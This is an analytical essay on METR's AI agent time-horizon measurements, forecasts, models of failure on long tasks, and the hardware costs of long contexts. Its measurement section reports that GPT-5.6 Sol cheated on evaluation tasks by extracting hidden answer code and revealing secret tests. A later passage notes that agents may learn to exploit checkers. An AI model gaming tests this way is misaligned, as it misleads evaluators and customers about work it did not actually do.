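Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of AI agents had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Using the version 1.1 tasks, METR found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. All three figures predate the March correction, so the projections below start from Opus 4.5's uncorrected time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. They count a working month as 167 hours.

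| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month | Horizon in November 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 207 days | 3.4-fold | September 2028 | 540 working years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 | 660,000 working years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 | 6 billion working years |

The three trends give dates for a one-month horizon that differ by about a year and a half, and horizons for 2035 that differ by a factor of about ten million. Even the slowest trend gives a horizon whose meaning is unclear. The METR note leaves open whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's regular feedback or doing the whole job alone, because METR's tasks involve no exchanges with a person.

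Fitting a trend from a later start date uses less data but gives more weight to whatever drives progress now. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they will no longer be able to expand it so quickly.

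Part of the measured speed-up also comes from the change in tasks. On the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, and both changes make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, since it has seen no slowdown. Data from before a slowdown would be of little use for estimating where the curve would level off.

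On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a record horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40. She started from the slow 2019–2025 trend, which pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and added a little in case growth had sped up. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, Cotra, who now works at METR, described her forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), though she did not take the 12 hours literally.

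### Why the measurement reached its ceiling

Her caution was justified, because METR had very little data for measuring a 12-hour horizon. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just five of the 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

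Once an agent passes most of the long tasks, its 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) has to be extrapolated from a slope that depends mainly on shorter tasks. The logistic formula predicts almost perfect success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve much flatter and push the 50% point out to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

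Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. METR compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting its results from the rest. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same steepness for every model. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under this curve.

A few tasks can change a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop comes from five machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them, and the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere.

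Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably the ones whose lengths METR has overestimated most, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction for this would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. Applying this correction and leaving out the public tasks gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published 12 hours.

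When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when an agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR thinks the instructions in a scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats.

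METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting every cheated run as a failure gives 11 hours, which probably understates what the model could do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheated runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. A cheated run is a failure for a customer who wants the work done, so the 11-hour estimate is the most useful of the three. It is also slightly below the estimate for Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier.

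### Longer tasks in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

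This allows a rough check of the three trends, which give about 14 hours (doubling every 207 days), 24 hours (every 131 days) and 48 hours (every 89 days) for Astra's release in early September 2026. A 40-hour working week is closest to the fastest trend, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two faster rates. Because the tasks changed again, the match is weaker evidence than it would be on an unchanged test. The human times for the longest tasks are also estimates so far.

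METR also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

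### Are the human timings good enough?

Every horizon depends on how fast the people in the comparison worked. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task, and top engineers would be faster, according to the METR note. Familiarity makes an even larger difference. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve some problems from METR's own software as the people who maintain it. The agents' results on those problems were consistent with the contractors' times, so METR describes a two-hour horizon as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

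A constant error of this kind would not change the growth rate. If every task were really k times shorter for the relevant people, every horizon would be k times shorter, and each milestone would come later by

delay = log₂ k × doubling time

At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 5 delays every projected date by 10 months and a factor of 18 delays it by 18 months, which are small corrections for a forecast to 2036.

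An error that grows with task length is more serious, since it would make recent progress look faster than it was. METR replies that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so such an error would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. But Tom Cunningham, also at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated their lengths, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. METR's reply is therefore a much better defense of the 207-day figure than of the 89-day one.

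METR also excludes failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A failed five-hour attempt suggests that the task takes more than five hours, so including such attempts would raise both the estimated task lengths and the agents' time horizons.

An alternative is to replace the fixed 50% threshold with the human success rate at each task length. The horizon would then be the longest task on which an agent succeeds at least as often as a qualified person. This seems fairer on long tasks, where many people fail too. It would also change the shape of the trend, because an agent that did better than people at every length would have no finite horizon, so the line would eventually curve upwards without limit. The METR note calls it a good argument that an AI with general human-level ability should have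 an infinite horizon, in which case growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

But this comparison depends even more on the human data. In HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's tasks over a minute long, people succeeded in 286 of 558 timed attempts, or 51%. If half of the failures had nothing to do with difficulty, excluding them would raise the human success rate to 68%, and an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would do worse than people instead of better. For tasks of eight hours or more, where the best agents now need testing, METR had human timings for only five tasks in the January set, far too few to estimate how often people succeed.

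### Tidy tasks and other kinds of work

The tasks behind METR's chart are self-contained, have clear goals and are scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR therefore rejects the reading that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people who share the chart often imply this.

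Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but their results on messy and tidy tasks improved at a similar pace. In other METR work, success rates were substantially lower when scoring considered the overall quality of the work as well as whether it passed automatic tests.

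Developers also train their models on tasks that a computer can score. The METR note says that to avoid overestimating real performance, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own, which is hard. Scores on METR's tasks therefore probably improve somewhat faster than ability at the work those tasks are meant to represent. The November results on judgment also suggest this.

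Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap grows every month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon for this work at about three hours or a little less, compared with the working week reported for METR's new tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but a gap of more than tenfold is hard to explain by that difference alone.

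Horizons differ even more between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models process images poorly. The METR note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found exponential growth in the other domains too. If horizons for screen-based work also double every 131 days, being 40 to 100 times shorter means they are about two years behind those for software.

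On at least one benchmark, the time a task takes humans may not predict its difficulty for AI models at all. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs with known prices. Higher-priced jobs should usually take more hours, yet the models' success rate did not depend on price. The METR note does not explain this result.

### The 2025 projection so far

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month, if their results carried over to real software work. In their simple extrapolation, AI systems reach a horizon of 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031.

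Progress on METR's own tasks has been much faster than the study's doubling time implies. Starting from the study's 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that doubling time would give just under three hours a year later. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the interval is more than five hours.

A working month is about four times the 40 hours reported for Astra, so the time horizon would have to double twice more to reach it. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month around April 2027. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 207 days, it would do so in November 2027, still about a year before the projected range begins. At that slower rate, the date would slip to the end of 2028 only if the 40-hour figure were about four times too high.

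The condition about real work is harder to check, but OpenAI's figures can be used for a rough estimate. In March 2026 its agents completed 23% of the tasks that take two to four hours. By October they completed 35% of those that take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. From a horizon of just under three hours in October 2026, reaching a working month would take almost six doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would happen in about March 2030, five years after the projection. The estimate rests on two dates and one company's own measurements, and faster growth would bring the date forward. But the 2025 projection could be too slow for METR's tasks and still be about right for the real work they are meant to represent.

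## Mathematical models of failure on long tasks

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, but many buyers need far fewer failures. METR has too few tasks to measure the horizon at a 99% success rate, so estimating it requires a mathematical model of how failures increase with task length. Mathematical models that fit the existing data about equally well produce quite different estimates.

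### A fixed chance of error at each step

The simplest model splits a task into n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and assumes that the agent can never repair an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. Solving for the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s gives a formula used by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*:

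H = ln s / ln p

| Success per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Raising the per-step success rate p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the feasible task ten times as long. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the feasible length. Such a gain would barely change scores on a test of short questions, which is why Sinha and colleagues warn that short tests can give an illusion of slowing progress. The same formula implies that continuing the trend for ten more doublings of the horizon would require an error rate about a thousand times lower.

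### LeCun's argument against long outputs

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in 2023 to argue against models that generate text token by token. His posts, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, define e as the probability that any generated token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun wrote that training can lower e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that the solution is a model that does not generate text this way. He still called token-by-token models "doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*.

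The argument assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and treats the rest as an empirical question. If a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better, the formula does not describe those systems.

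Reasoning models recover from some errors by noticing a mistake and redoing that part of the work. If a model repairs 99% of its errors before they do damage, it can complete tasks 100 times as long at the same success rate, though success still falls exponentially with length. To avoid this exponential decline, the model must be able to check each step more on longer tasks. If checks are independent, doubling their number squares the chance that all of them miss an error, so the checking needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

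Results from reasoning models also contradict the formula's prediction that longer answers are worse. OpenAI's o1 scored far higher on the AIME when it had more compute per question, and reasoning models use that compute largely to produce longer reasoning.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to METR's timed tasks. It uses a hazard rate, the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given that none has occurred so far. Ord assumed that this rate, λ, stays the same for every minute that a person would need for the task. Cutting a task of length t into N equal pieces gives

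success = (1 − λt/N)^N, which approaches e^(−λt) as N grows.

Success equals one half when t is the 50% horizon h, so λ = ln 2 / h and

success = 2^(−t/h)

horizon at success rate p = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The horizon h therefore works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

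The model predicts that every agent's 80% horizon will be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of 16 hours, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours, but METR measured about 3.1 hours.

That one miss is weak evidence against the prediction, because METR's interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and a true value of 9.6 hours would fit the prediction exactly. The stronger evidence is that the ratio was also too low for other models, at about 0.2 in METR's 2025 study and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, these ratios depend on the curve that METR fits. METR found that reasonable alternatives raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons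 by up to 35%. If both maximum changes applied to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be about 0.3, close to Ord's prediction.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change during a task:

success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard rises or falls over time. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it declines, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. The estimate for people was 0.37, which Hamilton interprets as a sign that people correct their errors better than models do.

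This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in his February 2026 paper, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It was still unclear which curve to use instead, because the Weibull curve fitted seven of the AI models in Hamilton's analysis better and METR's logistic curve fitted another seven better.

### The 99% horizon

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. For Mythos Preview, the constant-hazard model gives

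16 hours × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 14 minutes.

The logistic curve through the measured 50% and 80% points, whose steepness is about 0.85, gives

16 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.85) ≈ 4 minutes.

A Weibull curve through the same two points gives about 2 minutes. All these figures are extrapolations beyond the data. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its January 2026 set had only 228 tasks across all lengths. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and the method would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero.

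The gap between the curves can be much wider than this. When Ord compared the curves Hamilton fitted to the full data, the Weibull's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The next table shows how many doublings would bring each 99% horizon up to an eight-hour task, and how long they would take.

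| Curve | 99% horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to reach 8 hours | Years at 4 months per doubling | Years at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 14 minutes | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Logistic | 4 minutes | 6.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Weibull | 2 minutes | 7.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The dates run from about December 2027 to October 2030, counting from METR's test in March 2026. That range is fairly narrow for a forecast to 2036, and the doubling time affects it slightly more than the curve does. But the calculation assumes that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast. Hamilton found no relation between a model's size and κ, which supports the assumption, although the ratio between METR's 80% and 50% horizons has varied between models. The dates also apply only to tidy software tasks like METR's.

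Under a constant hazard, raising the required success rate from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times shorter. Making up the difference takes another 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 months at the slower one.

### What repeated runs reveal

A success curve that flattens on long tasks does not prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent completes 45% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would complete 20% of eight-hour tasks (45% squared). It actually completes 36%, because nearly all its successes at either length are on the easier kind.

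Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proves a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Whenever the 80% horizon on a logistic curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Mythos Preview, the curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task.

Running the same task several times can help show whether tasks of the same length are equally hard. If they were, with a constant hazard and independent runs, the length at which four runs in a row succeed half the time would be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría that found this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks that take people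 equally long therefore seem to differ a lot in how hard they are for an agent.

Zhao's own analysis suggests that the hazard rises within tasks for the five best models tested on METR's original task set. On the enlarged set, this result disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks with human timings. It also rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. Even if it is right, a rising hazard could mean that errors accumulate during a run, or that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to distinguish these explanations.

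Agreement between runs is useful to a buyer who wants to know which jobs an agent can handle. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score it as the average over tasks of

(2q − 1)²

where q is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36. A task that always fails also scores 1, because the measure rewards predictability and ignores how much the agent gets done.

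They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even though accuracy had risen. Their overall score also covers whether an agent follows similar steps each time, spends similar amounts, copes with reworded instructions and accurately estimates its own confidence. An agent that finds the right answer by a different route each time loses points, so the score can stay flat while the share of successes rises. Accurate confidence estimates matter more for delegation, since an agent that can recognise its likely failures can pass those tasks to a person.

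Pass^k is the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks, so unlike the score above, it gives no credit for consistent failure. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of completing each task in each run, its pass^8 is 43%, compared with 90% for an agent that always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k to examine three possible causes of variation between runs: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses.

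### How errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues directly tested whether the chance of error stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned many five-letter words a number each, between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The instructions contained all the necessary knowledge and the complete plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

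Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but for the best model in the main experiment, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, the chance of a fully correct run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, an effect they call self-conditioning. It may happen because the models learned to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Much larger models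 handled correct histories almost perfectly, but still did worse after errors.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 was the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the earlier history helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond six additions. Under the p^n formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

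Adding up numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work, though Sinha and colleagues also observed self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests. Their measure of success counts a run as failed after any mistake, even one the model later corrects. The experiments show that error rates can change within a run, but they do not measure how often agents recover from mistakes in practice.

### A million steps without an error

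Longer runs are possible if each step starts without the earlier history and gets its own error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The paper used the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that attempt the puzzle in one go usually fail once it has more than five or six disks.

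Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for each move. The call receives only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER repeats each call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote goes wrong with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

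At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly that of GPT-4.1 mini, the small model that MAKER used, a million-step run without voting is almost certain to fail. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance of success to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. MAKER required a lead of three and completed the whole puzzle without an error.

For tasks of this kind, this answers LeCun's argument. The required vote lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost of s steps grows as s × ln s. A lead of three votes roughly triples the cost of each step. At the same error rate, a lead of five would be enough for a trillion steps.

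The formula holds only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the right answer's chance of winning to 23%. Even if only one step in 100,000 misled the model more often than not, a million-step task would contain about ten such steps, and more votes would make failure more likely.

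Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of these correlated errors. When they ran the same 10,000 random steps twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced these errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since both were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

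The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the method's designers knew the right strategy, could divide the work into tiny steps and could compare answers exactly. If each call had made several moves, the cost would have grown exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences would have had to match. Few office tasks come already divided into such steps, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open the question of how to divide them.

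### What retries and checks cost

If nobody can divide a task into checkable steps, a buyer can still retry the whole task. Under a constant hazard, an agent with half-life h needs an average of 2^(t/h) attempts to complete a task of length t, and this number doubles with every additional half-life of task length. The forum post *agent economics a botec on feasibility* points out that the cost of a person's work grows only in proportion to its length. It concludes that there is a sharp limit on the length of task an agent can do economically, and that lower prices barely change it.

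That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of a constant hazard. The table compares the constant-hazard model with a Weibull curve where κ is 0.6, the value Ord gives as typical.

| Task length | Attempts per success, constant hazard | Attempts per success, Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50% horizon | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × 50% horizon | 4 | 2.9 |
| 5 × 50% horizon | 32 | 6.2 |
| 10 × 50% horizon | 1,024 | 16 |

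Suppose a buyer retries a task until an attempt succeeds, and each attempt costs an amount proportional to the task's length. If the buyer can just afford tasks five times as long as the model's 50% horizon, cutting the price to a tenth raises that limit to less than eight times the horizon under constant hazard, and to almost 13 times under the Weibull curve.

The Weibull column is too optimistic if the curve flattens because some tasks are much harder than others. The average success rate then includes tasks that the model would fail however many times it tried. Among METR's tasks near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model failed every attempt on about a third, so even unlimited retries could raise its success rate on these tasks only from about half to about two-thirds.

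Retries also require something that recognises success. Suppose a checker accepts all correct work and lets through a share f of wrong work. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the share of accepted work that is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 50% and f at 1%, 99% of accepted results are correct, and the agent needs about two attempts on average for each accepted result. Where such a checker exists, a buyer in 2026 could get 99% reliability on tasks as long as the 50% horizon for about twice the price of one attempt, plus the cost of checking. Without a checker, the agent reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of a few minutes.

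A checker that lets through 10% of wrong work gives 91%. Adding a second checker of the same quality raises this to 99% if the two miss different errors, but leaves it at 91% if they miss the same ones. A copy of the model is therefore a doubtful check on the model's work, since it may miss the same errors the model did. An agent may also raise f by learning to exploit the checker, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with some of METR's tests.

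Many tasks have no easy way to check an answer. Brown and colleagues tested mathematics problems without an automatic checker. Nearly all the problems had a correct answer among the attempts, but automatic selection picked one for fewer than half. A person can review the work instead, but longer work tends to cost more to review. METR expects agents with longer horizons to fail in more complex ways, so that each human intervention takes more work. It also notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are damaging and hard to detect. The agent has to get those tasks right on its first attempt, along with any action that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

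## Engineering and physical limits on cost and length

Retries, votes and checkers improve reliability by using extra tokens, so the length of task an agent can finish at a reasonable price depends on how far token prices can fall. Past prices alone can't show when the decline will end, so it helps to work out what a server does to produce a token, what each part of that work costs, and how much it can still be improved.

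### What a server does to produce a token

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that the server combines with the data for each token. Each weight in use takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The server also has to move the weights from memory to the chip's calculating units. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) compares the speed of calculation and memory reading on Nvidia's H100, the best-selling AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory.

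Llama 3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. To generate one token, an H100 chip needs 0.14 milliseconds to perform 140 billion operations and 42 milliseconds to read 140 gigabytes of weights from memory. (The weights don't fit in one H100's 80 gigabytes, but splitting them across several chips leaves the total chip time about the same.) When the server generates text for a single user, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

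Servers therefore process many requests at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. An H100 needs about 295 simultaneous requests to keep its calculating units busy. The technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) assumes that an H800, a chip similar to the H100, rents for $2 an hour. At that price, reading the weights costs about $23 per million output tokens when the server handles one request at a time, and 23 cents when it handles 100 at once.

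Larger batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer for the next token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off, including delays in the network between chips. Customers who want faster answers pay more because they need smaller batches.

Very little of the $2 goes on electricity. An H100 draws about 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. According to Epoch AI, it sold for about $26,000 in 2025, which comes to 74 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. The rest covers the server, network, building and staff, the hours when nobody rents the chip, and the owner's profit. A chip that is busy half the time costs $1.48 per useful hour in purchase price alone, so idle time adds more to the cost than electricity. The company that sells the tokens then adds its own margin.

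### The two costs of a long input

In the standard design, the model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, a step known as attention. For every token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the newest token's query with each earlier key to score how relevant that token is, then averages the values using the scores as weights. With *s* earlier tokens and lists of length *d*, this takes 4 × *s* × *d* operations. Llama 3 70B does it in 64 parallel "heads" in each of its 80 layers, with *d* = 128:

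attention operations for one token = 4 × 128 × 64 × 80 × *s* ≈ 2.6 million × *s*

Past about 53,000 earlier tokens, this exceeds the 140 billion operations for the weights. While the model reads a prompt of *n* tokens, the average token has *n*/2 others before it, so the whole prompt takes

140 billion × *n* + 1.3 million × *n*² operations.

The next table converts this into H100 time, priced at $2 an hour, for chips running at full speed. Chips run slower in practice, so actual costs are higher.

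| Prompt length (tokens) | Share of the work due to attention | Chip time | Cost of reading the prompt once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9% | 1.5 seconds | $0.0009 |
| 100,000 | 48% | 27 seconds | $0.015 |
| 1 million | 90% | 24 minutes | $0.81 |
| 10 million | 99% | 37 hours | $74 |

Increasing context length from one million to ten million tokens multiplies the cost by more than ninety. Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind chose not to release the ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its high cost.

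The second cost is memory. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens at every step, the server keeps them in the KV cache. Its size is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × *d* × bytes per number × *s*

where the 2 stands for keys and values. For Llama 3 70B this gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens therefore take 328 gigabytes, more than the memory of four H100s, though the text itself takes up only about four megabytes.

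The server rereads this cache for every token it writes, and batching doesn't reduce that reading because each request has its own cache. Once the requests in a batch hold more than about 427,000 tokens in total, the server spends longer reading caches than weights. A batch of 100 reaches that total when its requests average 4,300 tokens. At $2 an hour, reading the cache adds about $7 per million output tokens with a 128,000-token context and $54 with a million-token context.

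Long requests also leave less memory for other users. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) calculates that 100 simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each to a model of this kind need about a terabyte of cache, seven times the size of the model's weights.

### Making the cache smaller

Llama 3 70B already shrinks its cache to an eighth of the size it would otherwise be by having its 64 query heads share eight sets of keys and values. The older Llama 2 13B doesn't share them and needs 0.82 megabytes per token, although it has less than a fifth as many weights. DeepSeek went further by storing a short summary of each token's keys and values. According to Singh, this reduced DeepSeek-V2's cache to 69,120 bytes per token, about a fifth of Llama 3 70B's figure. In both designs the cache still grows in proportion to the input.

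Storing each cached number in fewer bits also helps. Singh reports that simple methods lose quality quickly below four bits, while more careful ones reach three bits with very little loss. A cache that already uses four bits per number can shrink at most fourfold this way, to one bit per number.

Another option is to delete tokens that look unimportant. SnapKV, one such method, keeps around a quarter of the tokens and closely matches the full cache on common benchmarks. But the deletion is permanent, so a task that depends on a deleted passage fails. Summaries of an agent's history have the same weakness.

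Some savings don't reduce quality but can be made only once. Older servers wasted 60% to 80% of their cache memory by reserving space that requests never used. Allocating memory in small blocks, now the standard practice, cut the waste to below 4%. Servers can also share one cache among requests that begin with the same text, or move idle caches to cheaper memory and disks, though transfer speed between devices then becomes the bottleneck.

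### Sparse attention

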